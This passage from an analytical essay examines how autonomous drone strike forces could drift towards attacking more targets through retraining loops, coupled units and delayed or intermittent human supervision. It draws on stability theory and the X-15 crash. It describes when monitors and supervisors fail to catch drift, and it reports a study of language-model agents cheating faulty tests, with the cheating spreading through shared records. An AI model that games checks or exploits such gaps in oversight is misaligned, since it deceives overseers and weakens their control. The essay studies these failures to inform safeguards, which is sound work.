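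Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that commanders infer outcomes instead of observing them, because information about effects on the ground passes through the same data systems that informed the decision. Decisions may then be "reinforced by internally generated outputs rather than externally verified conditions". Errors compound while the operation appears to commanders to be going well, and the risk of escalation rises.

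Suppose the drones' recognition model wrongly gives a certain type of tractor a score of 92, and a drone strikes one. A second drone photographs the wreck, and the same model examines the picture and reports a destroyed vehicle. The second report looks like confirmation, but it adds almost no evidence that the first was right, because the same flaw produced both. Further reports of this kind would not add any more.

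Annett and Giordano's essay cites no documented cases or measurements, so its argument supports the claim that the loop is plausible but doesn't show how often it occurs. They recommend continually checking the system against conditions outside it. Their earlier essay, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), also called for immediate human evaluation and approval of each engagement, which would mean that a force no longer delegated the decision to engage.

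### When repeated retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) began a general statistical theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the thing it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The theory is about what happens if the bank keeps retraining its model on data that its previous model helped produce.

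Each round of retraining chooses the parameters that minimise the average loss, a measure of error, on the data that appeared under the previous parameters. Three constants determine whether this settles down:

- **Sensitivity, ε**, limits how strongly the data react to the model. If the parameters move by a distance of 1, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε. The distance between two distributions is the "earth mover's distance": if each is a pile of sand, it is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other.
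- **Joint smoothness, β**, limits how abruptly the loss can change slope. If the parameters or a data point move by 1, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most β.
- **Strong convexity, γ**, is a minimum on how sharply the loss curves upwards. The loss must curve at least as much as the parabola γθ²/2, where θ is the parameter. With a large γ, the data pin down the best parameters firmly.

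Perdomo and colleagues proved that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, this factor is below one, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, a model that best fits the data it generates.

With one parameter and a loss of half the squared error, β and γ are both 1, so the condition is that ε is below 1. For the drones, this means that a one-point fall in the threshold shifts the data, and so the next threshold, by less than one point. A starting drift of 2 points shrinks to about 0.2 points after ten rounds if each round multiplies it by 0.8, and grows to about 12 points if each round multiplies it by 1.2. Ten rounds take ten days if engineers retrain every night and ten months if they retrain monthly.

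Retraining moves the threshold towards a stable point, which may not be the authorised setting. Suppose each round retains 0.8 times the existing drift, and biased reports lower the threshold by another 2 points. The drift x then settles where x = 2 + 0.8x, which is 10 points. Retraining converges, but to a threshold of 80 instead of the authorised 90.

Convergence can fail if the factor is one or more, and Perdomo and colleagues constructed examples of this. It can also fail if the loss is not smooth or not strongly convex. In one of their examples, the data flip whenever the model crosses a halfway mark, so retraining jumps between 0 and 1 forever rather than growing without limit. A factor above one does not make failure certain for a particular system, because the factor is an upper limit. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a loss of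 the guarantee. The guarantee is also lost when a force fails the test based on the EPR ratio.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) loosens this condition for cases in which some of the data does not react to the model. It finds that the factor shrinks in proportion to that share. If a quarter of the drones' training data came from a source that their strikes could not influence, a factor of 1.2 would fall to 0.9 and the loop would settle.

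The data have to be independent, though, and old data from the same loop may not help. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) models AI systems that retrain on public information they have partly shaped. Distortions die away if and only if a single amplification factor is below one. In the basic equations, which do not include filtering of AI content, keeping a larger share of previous data slows the growth of an unstable distortion but cannot stop it, because those data contain the earlier error. The setting is civilian, and the result comes from a simplified model that assumes small errors.

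These results are hard to apply to weapons. The loss of a deep neural network is generally not convex, so the 2020 theorem does not cover the recognition model in a modern drone, although it might cover a single threshold applied to that model's output. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data. That allows for an opponent who reacts in a fixed way, like loan applicants who adjust their records to suit the bank's model, but not for an enemy who invents a new kind of camouflage. Finally, the theorem concerns minimising error, while a strike policy may be maximising reported hits.

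### The X-15 crash of 1967

One accident in the history of adaptive control involved the X-15, an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space. The third X-15 had an adaptive flight controller, the MH-96, which adjusted its own gains, meaning how strongly it moved the control surfaces to correct an error. High gains made the aircraft respond better, but gains that were too high would make it oscillate. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the controller monitored the frequencies where instability usually began, raising the gains when it detected no oscillations and lowering them when it did. This design kept the aircraft close to the limit of stability. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the two with conventional controllers.

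On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 up for its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr give the timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system, and malfunction lights came on. The aircraft began to yaw slowly to the right. Adams seems to have read one instrument as if it were in the other of its two display modes. Ground controllers kept telling him that he looked good. About four minutes into the flight he reported a spin. He came out of it half a minute later in an inverted dive, and seven seconds after that the MH-96 adaptive control system went into a limit cycle, a sustained oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth as far and as fast as they could go. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later and Adams died.

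Dydek and colleagues rebuilt the aircraft and the controller in a simulation, using the radio transcript to reconstruct the order of events. They modeled the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its planned path near the top of its climb, spun and went into a limit cycle, much as the real one had. Adams had recovered from the spin, but the simulated aircraft did not. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which recovered under the same fault. This controller compares the aircraft with a reference model of how it should behave and allows for the limits of the control surfaces.

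They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with the modern design. A simulation of one assumed fault can't establish that. Barshi and colleagues find several other causes, including untested equipment and a ground crew that could have aborted the flight when the first warnings appeared. They also think Adams forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation. It is right to say that the controller "contributed to" the crash, as NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* does.

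The crash does show that an adaptive system can work well for dozens of flights and then fail in conditions its designers did not allow for. It also shows that an off switch is of little use to an overloaded person who doesn't realise that it is time to use it. But the comparison with strike policies fails in several places:

- The MH-96 adjusted how hard it pursued a fixed goal, which was to make the aircraft turn as the pilot commanded. A strike policy that drifts changes which objects it attacks.
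- Gyroscopes measured the MH-96's error directly and at once. No sensor measures whether a strike was wrongful.
- The MH-96 failed through a violent oscillation that lasted seconds. The drift of the twenty drones would build up over days and might look like success.
- The air did not learn from the X-15 or try to deceive it.

The second difference makes the remedy hard to transfer. The modern controller is stable because engineers could specify how the aircraft should respond and measure how far its actual response differed. Nobody has an equally precise reference model for a lawful and proportionate attack.

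### If the model is frozen

The main objection to the premise that policies adapt is that fielded weapons may not. Engineers may train a model, test it, load it onto a drone and never update it. The drone found in Zaporizhzhia is consistent with this, as are cheap onboard chips that can run a small model but would struggle to train one. If the model's parameters are frozen and it has no memory of earlier strikes, amplification during a flight is zero. The drone may still attack the wrong target, but that mistake will not make its next attack more likely.

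This is a good objection to any scenario in which a drone becomes more aggressive in the course of an afternoon. It is weaker against drift in the force as a whole. If engineers load a new version every week and results from the last version helped to train it, the policy adapts in weekly steps even though no drone ever learns anything. The twenty drones already work like this, in daily steps. The X-62A team completed such a cycle overnight, and Ukrainian developers have strong reasons to keep theirs short. (A swarm could have both kinds of learning at once, at different levels.)

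Freezing the model between updates still helps because it gives people a fixed version to examine. They can run the old and new versions on the same images and see whether the new one would fire in more cases. This increases corrective authority in the drift equation, provided that someone makes the comparison and can reject the new version. An army under pressure to counter the enemy's latest camouflage may skip the comparison, even if its rules require retesting.

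Public evidence does not show how far the objection or the reply applies to current weapons. Confirming that a model is frozen would require comparing its parameters and stored data before and after a flight, and no army has published such a comparison. Confirming that drift builds up between versions would require the firing thresholds of successive versions, the share of training data that came from the weapon's own strikes, and a record of who approved each release. Some of this information may be recoverable from wreckage. If other weapons' computers are as readable as the one from Zaporizhzhia, those collected from several months of attacks might show whether the firing threshold had changed.

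## Local safety constraints and the stability of the whole force

A local safety constraint is a limit that one weapon or subsystem can check and obey by itself, such as a maximum number of engagements per hour. A force has joint stability if the whole force, with its parts interacting, returns towards its authorised behaviour after a disturbance. The third premise of the argument is that a force can lack joint stability even if every weapon in it obeys its local constraints.

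People often confuse two kinds of failure. In the first, permitted actions add up to more than anyone wanted. This can do great harm, but it is not an instability, and commanders can calculate the worst case before launch. In the second, units amplify one another's drift, and the harm has no such obvious limit.

### Permitted actions that add up

Suppose each of the twenty drones may make at most two engagements an hour. If all of them find targets in the same hour, the force can make forty engagements without any drone exceeding its limit. Commanders who expected about ten, because the drones seldom find targets at the same time, would see four times as many. No drone has learned anything or influenced another, and the number falls again when the targets run out.

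Such coincidences are more common when the drones react to the same things. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of shopping agents that all respond to the same price and switch to the same seller at once, although each acts only for its own user. Twenty drones with the same recognition model would all respond to the same convoy, and might all mistake the same type of tractor for a truck. In the shopping example, the coincidence becomes a feedback loop if the seller then raises its price and all the agents move to the next seller.

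Spera (2026) proved in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two agents can sometimes reach a forbidden capability together even when neither can reach it alone. This happens when the capability needs two ingredients and each agent has one. For example, one drone may search a town but carries no warhead, while another carries a warhead and accepts coordinates from other drones but may not search the town. Together they can find and strike a target there, though neither could alone. Spera notes that security engineers have studied combinations like this for decades. The proof is deliberately simple, but it means that checking each drone separately is not enough to establish that the pair is safe.

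A shared counter that allows the force ten engagements an hour would prevent the total of forty. But every drone would need radio contact with the counter, and the risk of jamming is a main reason for making drones autonomous. Commanders could instead divide the ten engagements in advance, allowing half the drones one each in even-numbered hours and the other half one each in odd-numbered hours. This works without radio, though a drone that met a whole convoy would have to let most of it pass.

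Local limits are enough to meet some safety requirements for a whole group. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) proves that if every agent in a group obeys its own collision constraints, no two agents collide, provided that each agent can observe its neighbours' positions and velocities and starts in compliance. The result holds because every collision involves a pair of agents, so a rule for every pair covers the whole group. A limit on total engagements is harder to divide into local rules.

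### Two units that reinforce each other

So far the twenty drones have shared one threshold. We now split them into two units of ten, each with its own threshold and learning program, and call the units' drifts x and y. Each unit on its own corrects itself at a rate of 1 per hour, which means its corrective authority exceeds its own amplification by 1.

Suppose that each program also learns from the other unit's reports. When the second unit drifts by y points, it attacks more doubtful objects and reports more hits, and these lower the first unit's threshold at ky points per hour. The first unit affects the second in the same way. Leaving out the random shocks, the equations are

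dx/dt = −x + ky

dy/dt = −y + kx

Adding them gives the rate of change of the total drift, and subtracting them gives that of the difference:

d(x + y)/dt = (k − 1)(x + y)

d(x − y)/dt = −(k + 1)(x − y)

The difference between the two units always shrinks, so they become more alike. Their total shrinks if k is below 1 but grows if k is above 1, which makes the pair unstable even though each unit is stable alone.

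In the table, one bad batch of reports has given the first unit a drift of 2 points, while the second starts at zero.

| Hours | First unit, k = 0.5 | Second unit, k = 0.5 | First unit, k = 1.2 | Second unit, k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

In the unstable case, the first unit's drift falls by a third in the first hour. A supervisor watching only that unit would think it was recovering, even though much of the drift had moved to neighboring units.

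Testing one unit at a time would miss the instability, which appears only when both units run together. If a tester disturbs the first unit while holding the second at its authorised threshold, y is zero and the first unit recovers at a rate of 1 per hour, whatever the value of k.

The joint test also has to use the number of units that will be deployed. Suppose each unit influences every other unit at strength k. If n units all have the same drift x, each unit's self-correction removes drift at rate x, while the other n − 1 units add drift at rate (n − 1)kx. The force is therefore stable when (n − 1)k is below 1. With k at 0.1, this value is 0.9 for ten units, which are stable, and 1.1 for twelve, which are not. A force could pass a realistic trial with ten units and fail after commanders added two identical ones.

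Two units may influence each other unequally. If the first unit affects the second at strength p and the second affects the first at strength q, the pair is unstable when p times q exceeds 1. For example, a pair with strengths of 0.5 and 3 is unstable. If either strength is zero, the pair is stable however large the other is, so an army could break the loop by letting only one unit learn from the other.

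One objection is that commanders could give each unit an absolute floor, such as a threshold that never falls below 87. Drift would then stop at 3 points in each unit, whatever the value of k. This objection narrows the third premise. In the earlier example, the drones' compliance does not limit the drift because they compare each object with the current threshold, which can move.

Even so, a floor does not make the pair stable. With k at 1.2, a disturbance towards permissiveness sends both thresholds down to the floor of 87, where they stay. If commanders chose 87 as the lowest threshold they could tolerate in one unit occasionally, their whole force would then operate there permanently, with every unit still complying with the constraint.

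### Larger networks and the sign of the coupling

Nagaraj (2026), in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, analysed any number of models that adapt themselves and influence one another. The setting is a firm that runs several generative AI models and has to manage the risk they pose together. For model i, the equation is

dWᵢ = [−αWᵢ + γ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(Φ − Wⱼ)] dt + σ dBᵢ

- **Wᵢ** is the state of model i, a summary of how far its settings have moved. For a drone unit it would be the drift.
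- **α** is the rate at which each model corrects itself.
- **γ** is the strength of the coupling.
- **Aᵢⱼ** is the share of the outside influence on model i that comes from model j. The shares for each model add up to 1, which makes the matrix A "row-normalised", and no model influences itself.
- **Φ** is a fixed target that all the models share.
- **σ dBᵢ** is the random part.

The system's stability depends on the eigenvalues of A. If replacing each model's drift with the weighted average of its neighbours' drifts multiplies every drift by the same number, that number is an eigenvalue. For example, suppose five models are all connected to one another, and one has a drift of 4 while the others have a drift of −1. The first model's neighbours average −1, and the neighbours of each of the others average 0.25. Every new drift is −0.25 times the old one, so −0.25 is an eigenvalue.

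A pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks at the rate α + γλ. If λ is negative and the coupling is strong enough, this rate becomes negative and the pattern grows. The most negative eigenvalue causes trouble first, so the threshold is

γ* = α / |λmin|

The average squared state stays bounded when γ is below γ* and grows without limit when γ is above it. With α at 0.1, Nagaraj's threshold for five models is 0.40 in a complete network, where every model is connected to every other. It is 0.124 in a ring, where each model has two neighbours, and 0.10 in a star, where four models are connected only to a hub. Simulations of the same equation gave thresholds of 0.404, 0.120 and 0.100. A simpler test, which uses the sum of squares as a Lyapunov function, certifies the star as stable only up to 0.08, so it rejects some stable systems.

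The sign of the coupling should be checked before these numbers are applied to a strike force. In Nagaraj's equation, the other models enter with a minus sign, so if they have drifted upwards, they push model i downwards. The coupling therefore drives the models apart, although Nagaraj describes it as a pull towards an average of the target and the other models. A drift that all the models share fades fastest, at the rate α + γ. The pattern that becomes unstable is one in which the models drift in different directions. In the star, for example, the hub drifts one way and the outer models drift the other.

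In the two drone units, by contrast, drift in one adds to drift in the other. In a larger network, the coupling term becomes +γ Σⱼ AᵢⱼWⱼ. If the largest drift of any unit is m, self-correction reduces it at the rate αm, while the other units add γ times an average of their drifts, which is at most γm. If γ is below α, the largest drift must therefore shrink. If γ is above α and all the units have the same drift, every unit's drift grows. The threshold for γ is therefore α in every row-normalised network, whatever its shape.

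| Network of five, α = 0.1 | Most negative eigenvalue | Threshold when units push apart | Threshold when units reinforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | −0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Ring | −0.809 | 0.124 | 0.10 |
| Star | −1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Nagaraj points out that replacing a central hub with a fully connected network quadruples the coupling that a system can tolerate, but an army with mutually reinforcing units would gain nothing from this change. The two-unit example doesn't show this difference because both signs give the same threshold when there are only two units.

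Which sign fits a strike force depends on what the units exchange:

- If each unit adds the others' reported hits to its own evidence, the coupling is reinforcing, as in the two-unit example.
- If the units draw on a shared allowance of engagements, a busy unit leaves fewer for the rest. They report fewer hits, and their programs have less reason to lower the threshold. This coupling pushes units apart, so the shared counter that prevents adding up might also dampen a common drift.
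- If each unit only moves its threshold part of the way towards its neighbours' average, the coupling cannot destabilise the force at any strength. The unit with the largest drift is always moving towards a number no larger than its own. One unit's error spreads to the others but does not grow.

The escalation argument depends on units reinforcing one another, which seems the most likely effect when they pool strike reports that count doubtful hits as successes. But a program that replaces its own evidence with pooled reports, rather than adding them to it, behaves more like the averaging case. No army has published measurements that would establish whether units reinforce one another, let alone how strongly.

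Coupling that pushes units apart could also increase the use of force, though less directly. In a complete network, some units would become more permissive and others more cautious, while the average drift would stay near zero. But a threshold authorised at 90 can rise by only 10 points and fall by 90, and a cautious unit cannot reduce its strikes below zero. So the extra strikes by the permissive units could easily outnumber those the cautious units gave up.

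Nagaraj acknowledges the limits of the analysis. The equation is linear, and every model in it corrects itself at the same rate. The simulations run the equation itself, so they check the algebra and not the behaviour of real AI systems.

### Drift that separate monitors miss

Nagaraj also proves a theorem about whether anyone notices hidden drift. The theorem assumes no coupling. A small bias pushes every model in the same direction, and each settles at a slightly shifted position, but the shift does not grow. The theorem is therefore not a result about instability, though it is easy to mistake for one.

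In the numerical example, each of ten models has a squared-drift measure that normally averages 0.0249. An individual alarm sounds when one model's measure reaches twice its normal level (0.0498), and a joint alarm sounds when the total for all ten reaches one and a half times its normal level (0.373). The bias raises the average to 0.0414 per model, for a total of 0.414, which sets off the joint alarm but none of the individual ones.

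Much of this depends on the choice of alarm levels. If the individual alarms had also sounded at one and a half times normal, nine of the ten would have gone off. The joint alarm can reasonably be stricter, because random fluctuations partly cancel when a monitor adds up ten models, but a shared bias does not. Similarly, a one-point fall in every drone's threshold deserves more attention than a one-point fall in a single drone's. Watching for a shared fall would help a supervisor see drift early, but this gives no evidence that the drift would reinforce itself.

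### A swarm with bounded learning

*Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (Bychkov, 2026) gives the best mathematical case against the third premise. It proves that, under certain conditions, the total error of a swarm that learns in three ways at once stays below a fixed level however long the swarm operates.

| Level | What changes | Interval in the examples |
|---|---|---|
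| Fast | Each drone's own controller, by Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between artificial neurons that are active together | 20 milliseconds |
| Middle | The policy that coordinates the group, by reinforcement learning | 2 seconds |
| Slow | The learning rules themselves, by meta-learning | 20 seconds |

The levels form a loop. When a drone's controller changes, the numerical summary of that drone sent to the coordinator also changes. The coordinator's policy then changes, and the coordinator sends back a signal that speeds up or slows down learning in the controllers. Meanwhile, the slow level alters the controllers' learning rules. In principle, each level could keep destabilizing the others.

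Bychkov prevents this with "contracts", which are conditions that software can check while the swarm is running. Six of them matter for the proof:

- A drone's controller may change only by a small amount in one step, 0.0001 in the examples.
- The controller's safety outputs in dangerous situations must stay exactly as they were at the start.
- The coordination policy may change only by a limited amount in one update.
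- The network that summarises the drones for the coordinator must be accurate to within a set error.
- Each adaptation must finish within a critical time.
- Later adaptations must not need more steps, on average, than earlier ones.

The proof also requires the three levels to run at well-separated speeds, and it requires weight decay, a term in the learning rule that pulls large connection strengths back towards zero. Without weight decay, a cap on the size of each step doesn't limit the total change. At fifty steps a second, steps of 0.0001 in the same direction would add up to 18 in an hour, so the adding-up problem occurs over time as well as across drones.

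Under these conditions, Bychkov calculates the following bounds.

| | Ten drones | Thirty drones | A hundred drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the error | 47.2 | 75.1 | 129.3 |
| Ideal reward | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Bound as a share of ideal | 47% | 25% | 13% |

Nearly all of the error bound comes from coordination, and this part grows roughly with the square root of the number of drones. As a share of the ideal reward, the bound falls for larger swarms because Bychkov assumes that the ideal reward grows in proportion to swarm size. These are worst-case figures, and the actual error may be much smaller.

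"Error" here means lost coordination reward. A swarm that attacked far too many vehicles in perfect formation would have no error, so the bounds provide little information about escalation.

The frozen safety outputs depend only on connections that no level of learning can change, so they stay fixed however the rest of the swarm adapts. If the twenty drones' firing decision worked this way, drift would be zero at any strength of coupling, and a local constraint would have protected the whole force from it. But everything the decision depends on would also have to be frozen, including the recognition model, so the drones could not learn to see through new camouflage. The swarm could still learn to fly where there are more vehicles, and a fixed firing rule would then produce more strikes.

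Bychkov also breaks three of the conditions, one at a time. Without the cap on each step, the bound for thirty drones rises from 75.1 to about 1,577, which is more than five times the ideal reward and too large to be a useful guarantee. If the coordinator updates every 20 seconds instead of every 2, the bound grows about tenfold. Both bounds remain finite, although Bychkov's conclusion lists the missing cap as a cause of unbounded growth.

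Removing weight decay is the only change that makes anything grow without limit. In that example, the controller weights reach a size of 3.5 after 100 seconds and 350 after 10,000. Bychkov infers that the bound on the error also becomes infinite. This does not follow from the formulas, because the cap still limits how far the weights can move between coordination updates. But the guarantee no longer holds, because the contract on summary accuracy covers only weights up to a size of 71.

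The analysis leaves out communication delays and opponents who jam or deceive the drones, both of which a real strike force would face. It also depends on what Bychkov calls its central assumption, that a suitable reference process exists. This is an imaginary environment with fixed rules, in which a given change in the drones' summaries lowers the reward by at least as much as it does in the real, changing environment. Bychkov argues that the assumption is reasonable but does not prove it. The figures come from putting typical values into formulas, not from flights or a simulated swarm.

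Nagaraj's threshold and Bychkov's bounds are compatible because Nagaraj's models have no caps or frozen parts. Local limits can protect a whole force if they restrict the drifting quantity itself regardless of what other units do, but not if a unit can satisfy them at any level of drift.

### How behaviour spreads among agents

Whether real learning systems influence one another strongly enough to matter is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from far outside warfare. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it. The same report lists battlefields among the places where such dynamics could appear, and notes that research so far has mainly used small,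 abstract games.

In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) simulated agents learning to reach a goal on a square grid. The agents destabilised one another's learning just by learning at the same time, because whenever some changed their behaviour, the others faced a different environment and had to learn again. On small, uncrowded grids, the agents settled into reliable coordination. As the grids became larger or more crowded, coordination came and went, and eventually the agents jammed. Nothing on the grid resembled a strike. However, learning can also help. In *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, Itkin (2026) found that it partly protected 240 simulated agents against instability caused by late signals.

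*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest study of how behaviour spreads. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, built mostly on one OpenAI model, and did not involve weapons. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

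When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams that could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Among those who saw a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The promise of acceptance increased cheating even when agents had no cheat to copy. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told this.

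Cheating spread even when it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better, but only if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% when it was labelled as accepted.

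Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. The agents saw no labels showing which submissions had passed. On the first problem, where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

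The results also show that cheating does not always spread. On the second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, at 70% compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, this gap largely disappeared.

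The models' weights never changed, and behaviour spread only through a shared record. This matters for weapons because freezing every unit's model would not necessarily eliminate the coupling between units. The automatic check also resembles the strike reports that count a burning tractor as a hit, because both certify something that the rules forbid.

The comparison is clearly limited because Vaid's agents are language models that read their teammates' work and often cited its acceptance as a reason to copy it. A strike drone with a small recognition model doesn't read other units' work, so the influence would have to pass through whatever program pools the units' reports. Engineers could test for this influence by planting false hits in one unit's reports and checking whether another unit's threshold changes.

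## Human supervision that is delayed or intermittent

So far, the supervisor's corrections have responded to the current drift. The fourth premise is that real supervisors work from old information and are sometimes absent. Writers on autonomous weapons often worry that machines will "outpace" the people in charge of them, and the drift equation can give that word an exact meaning.

### Correction that arrives late

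Leave out the random shocks, and let the correction respond to the drift as it was T minutes ago:

dx/dt = a·x(t) − c·x(t − T)

T, the supervisory delay, is the time it takes for the drones' reports to reach the supervisor, for her to read them and decide, and for her order to travel back.

Late correction fails because it overshoots. Suppose the amplification rate a is 1 per minute, the correction rate c is 4 per minute and the delay T is half a minute, and the threshold has been 2 points below 90 for the past half-minute. The supervisor pushes it up at 8 points per minute for the next half-minute, because her reports still show it 2 points low. By then it is almost 2 points above 90. It is about 4 points too high after a minute and 8.5 points too low after two. Each swing is about twice as large as the last, although correction is four times as strong as amplification.

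To find the longest delay the force can tolerate, consider the border between stability and instability, where the drift swings forever without growing or fading. Such a drift has the form cos(ωt), where ω is the speed of the swing. The equation then becomes

−ω sin(ωt) = a cos(ωt) − c cos(ωt − ωT)

The last cosine equals cos(ωT)cos(ωt) + sin(ωT)sin(ωt). The two sides can agree at every moment only if the cosine terms balance and the sine terms balance, which requires

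a = c cos(ωT) and ω = c sin(ωT)

Squaring and adding these gives a² + ω² = c², so ω = √(c² − a²). The first condition gives ωT = arccos(a/c). The limit is therefore

T = arccos(a/c) / √(c² − a²)

*Stability region and critical delay* (Nishiguchi, 2021) gives a general form of this result for any c greater than a. Every disturbance dies out if the delay is below the critical delay, but some grow if it is above, and increasing the delay further never makes the system stable again.

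| a per minute | c per minute | Longest tolerable delay | Length of one full swing at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.94 minutes | 13.7 minutes |
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 1 | 4 | 0.34 minutes | 1.6 minutes |

A system can tolerate less delay when the correction is stronger. In the example above, the force would become stable if the supervisor halved her response from 4 to 2. *Stability margins and model-free control* (2014) reports the same effect in a simulated unstable system with a more elaborate controller. The system remained stable with a lag of 0.2 seconds when the controller's gain was 1, but only with lags up to about 0.16 seconds when the gain was 10.

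As c falls towards a, the tolerable delay rises towards 1/a but never reaches it, and when c is below a the drift grows even without a delay. So no correction proportional to the drift works once T reaches 1/a, which is the time an uncorrected drift takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Learning can reasonably be said to outpace proportional supervision when a correction takes at least that long to arrive.

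On this definition, a human supervisor is far too slow for some forces and easily fast enough for others. If a is 1 per minute, as it is for the force in the second row of the table, she has less than a minute. For the force in the earlier example, with a at 0.5 and c at 1.0 per hour, the limit is about 73 minutes. The ratio c/a is 2 for both forces, so it cannot show how much delay a force tolerates. A record of normal operation with prompt supervision cannot show this either. The force with rates of 5.0 and 5.5 per hour tolerates only 11 minutes, though its record would look the same as that of the force in the earlier example.

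### Ways round the delay limit

The limit applies to a supervisor who responds only to a delayed observation of the drift's size. One who also considers how fast the drift was changing can tolerate a longer delay. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, proved that this improvement has a ceiling. For a system with a single growth rate a, no fixed linear rule can handle every delay from zero up to a value greater than 2/a. They describe a rule that comes close to the ceiling but warn that it is not meant for practical use, since it may leave little margin for other errors. Rules that vary over time can exceed the ceiling.

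If the supervisor knows the delay exactly, she can also predict the current drift from the old report and the corrections already on their way. In principle this works for any delay, but the prediction multiplies any error in the old report by the same factor that the drift grows by during the delay. That factor is 7.4 for a delay of two minutes when a is 1. She also needs to know a, which is hard to estimate for the reasons given earlier.

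A simpler remedy is to order a specific setting, such as "set the threshold to 90", because a relative order, such as "raise the threshold by four points", can overshoot if it arrives late. A late order for a specific setting cannot overshoot, and the delay only allows growth to continue until the order arrives. This is a serious weakness in applying the delay formula to the twenty drones, since their supervisor can reset the threshold. Engineers can reset a policy with millions of parameters only if they have kept the authorised version and can reload it. They also have to discard the misleading strike reports, or the learning program will lower the threshold again from the same data.

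### Gaps in supervision

Suppose correction acts immediately but only part of the time, because the link fails or the supervisor is busy elsewhere. Drift grows by a = 1 per minute without correction, and correction reduces it by c = 3 per minute, so it shrinks by 2 per minute while she is present. Over a long period, drift shrinks only if she is present for more than a/c, or one third, of the time.

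A two-minute gap multiplies the drift by 7.4, and she needs one minute of active correction to undo it. How much the drift grows while she is away depends on the length of each absence, not on the share of time she is present. Suppose she is present 40% of the time, so that drift shrinks on average. If she alternates 36 seconds away with 24 seconds of supervision, each absence multiplies the drift by 1.8. With six minutes away and four minutes of supervision, the factor is about 400. A drift of a tenth of a point would then grow to 40 points before she returned, and the drones would meanwhile be attacking almost anything.

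Irregular gaps are worse than regular ones. Suppose the link fails about once an hour for an average of one minute, and a failure's chance of ending in the next moment does not depend on how long it has lasted. Supervision is then active more than 98% of the time, but the average squared drift still grows without limit. With each extra minute of length, outages become 2.7 times less likely but the squared drift is multiplied by 7.4, so the rare long outages dominate the average. With outages of this kind, the average squared drift stays bounded only if they last less than half a minute on average, however rarely they occur.

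A timer would fix this by making every drone stop attacking and freezing the learning program after two minutes without contact. An outage of an hour would then do no more damage than one of two minutes, and the mean square would be bounded again. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, use the example of a failed controller to show more generally that a system may become unstable if it spends too long without its controller or loses it too often.

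### Switching between stable regimes

In the cases above, the drift grows whenever supervision is missing. A force can also be stable in each of its operating conditions but become unstable because it switches between them. *Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) surveys the theory of such systems, in which a rule determines which of several sets of equations applies at each moment.

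The two drone units from the discussion of coupling provide an example. Each corrects itself at a rate of 1 per hour, and the pair is stable if only one unit learns from the other. Suppose that the radio can carry reports in only one direction at a time. In the first regime, the second unit learns from the first at a strength of 4, and in the second regime the first learns from the second:

- First regime: dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −y + 4x
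- Second regime: dx/dt = −x + 4y and dy/dt = −y

Either regime would eventually bring both drifts to zero. The table shows what happens if the link changes direction every hour and the first unit starts with a drift of 2 points.

| Hours | First unit's drift | Second unit's drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
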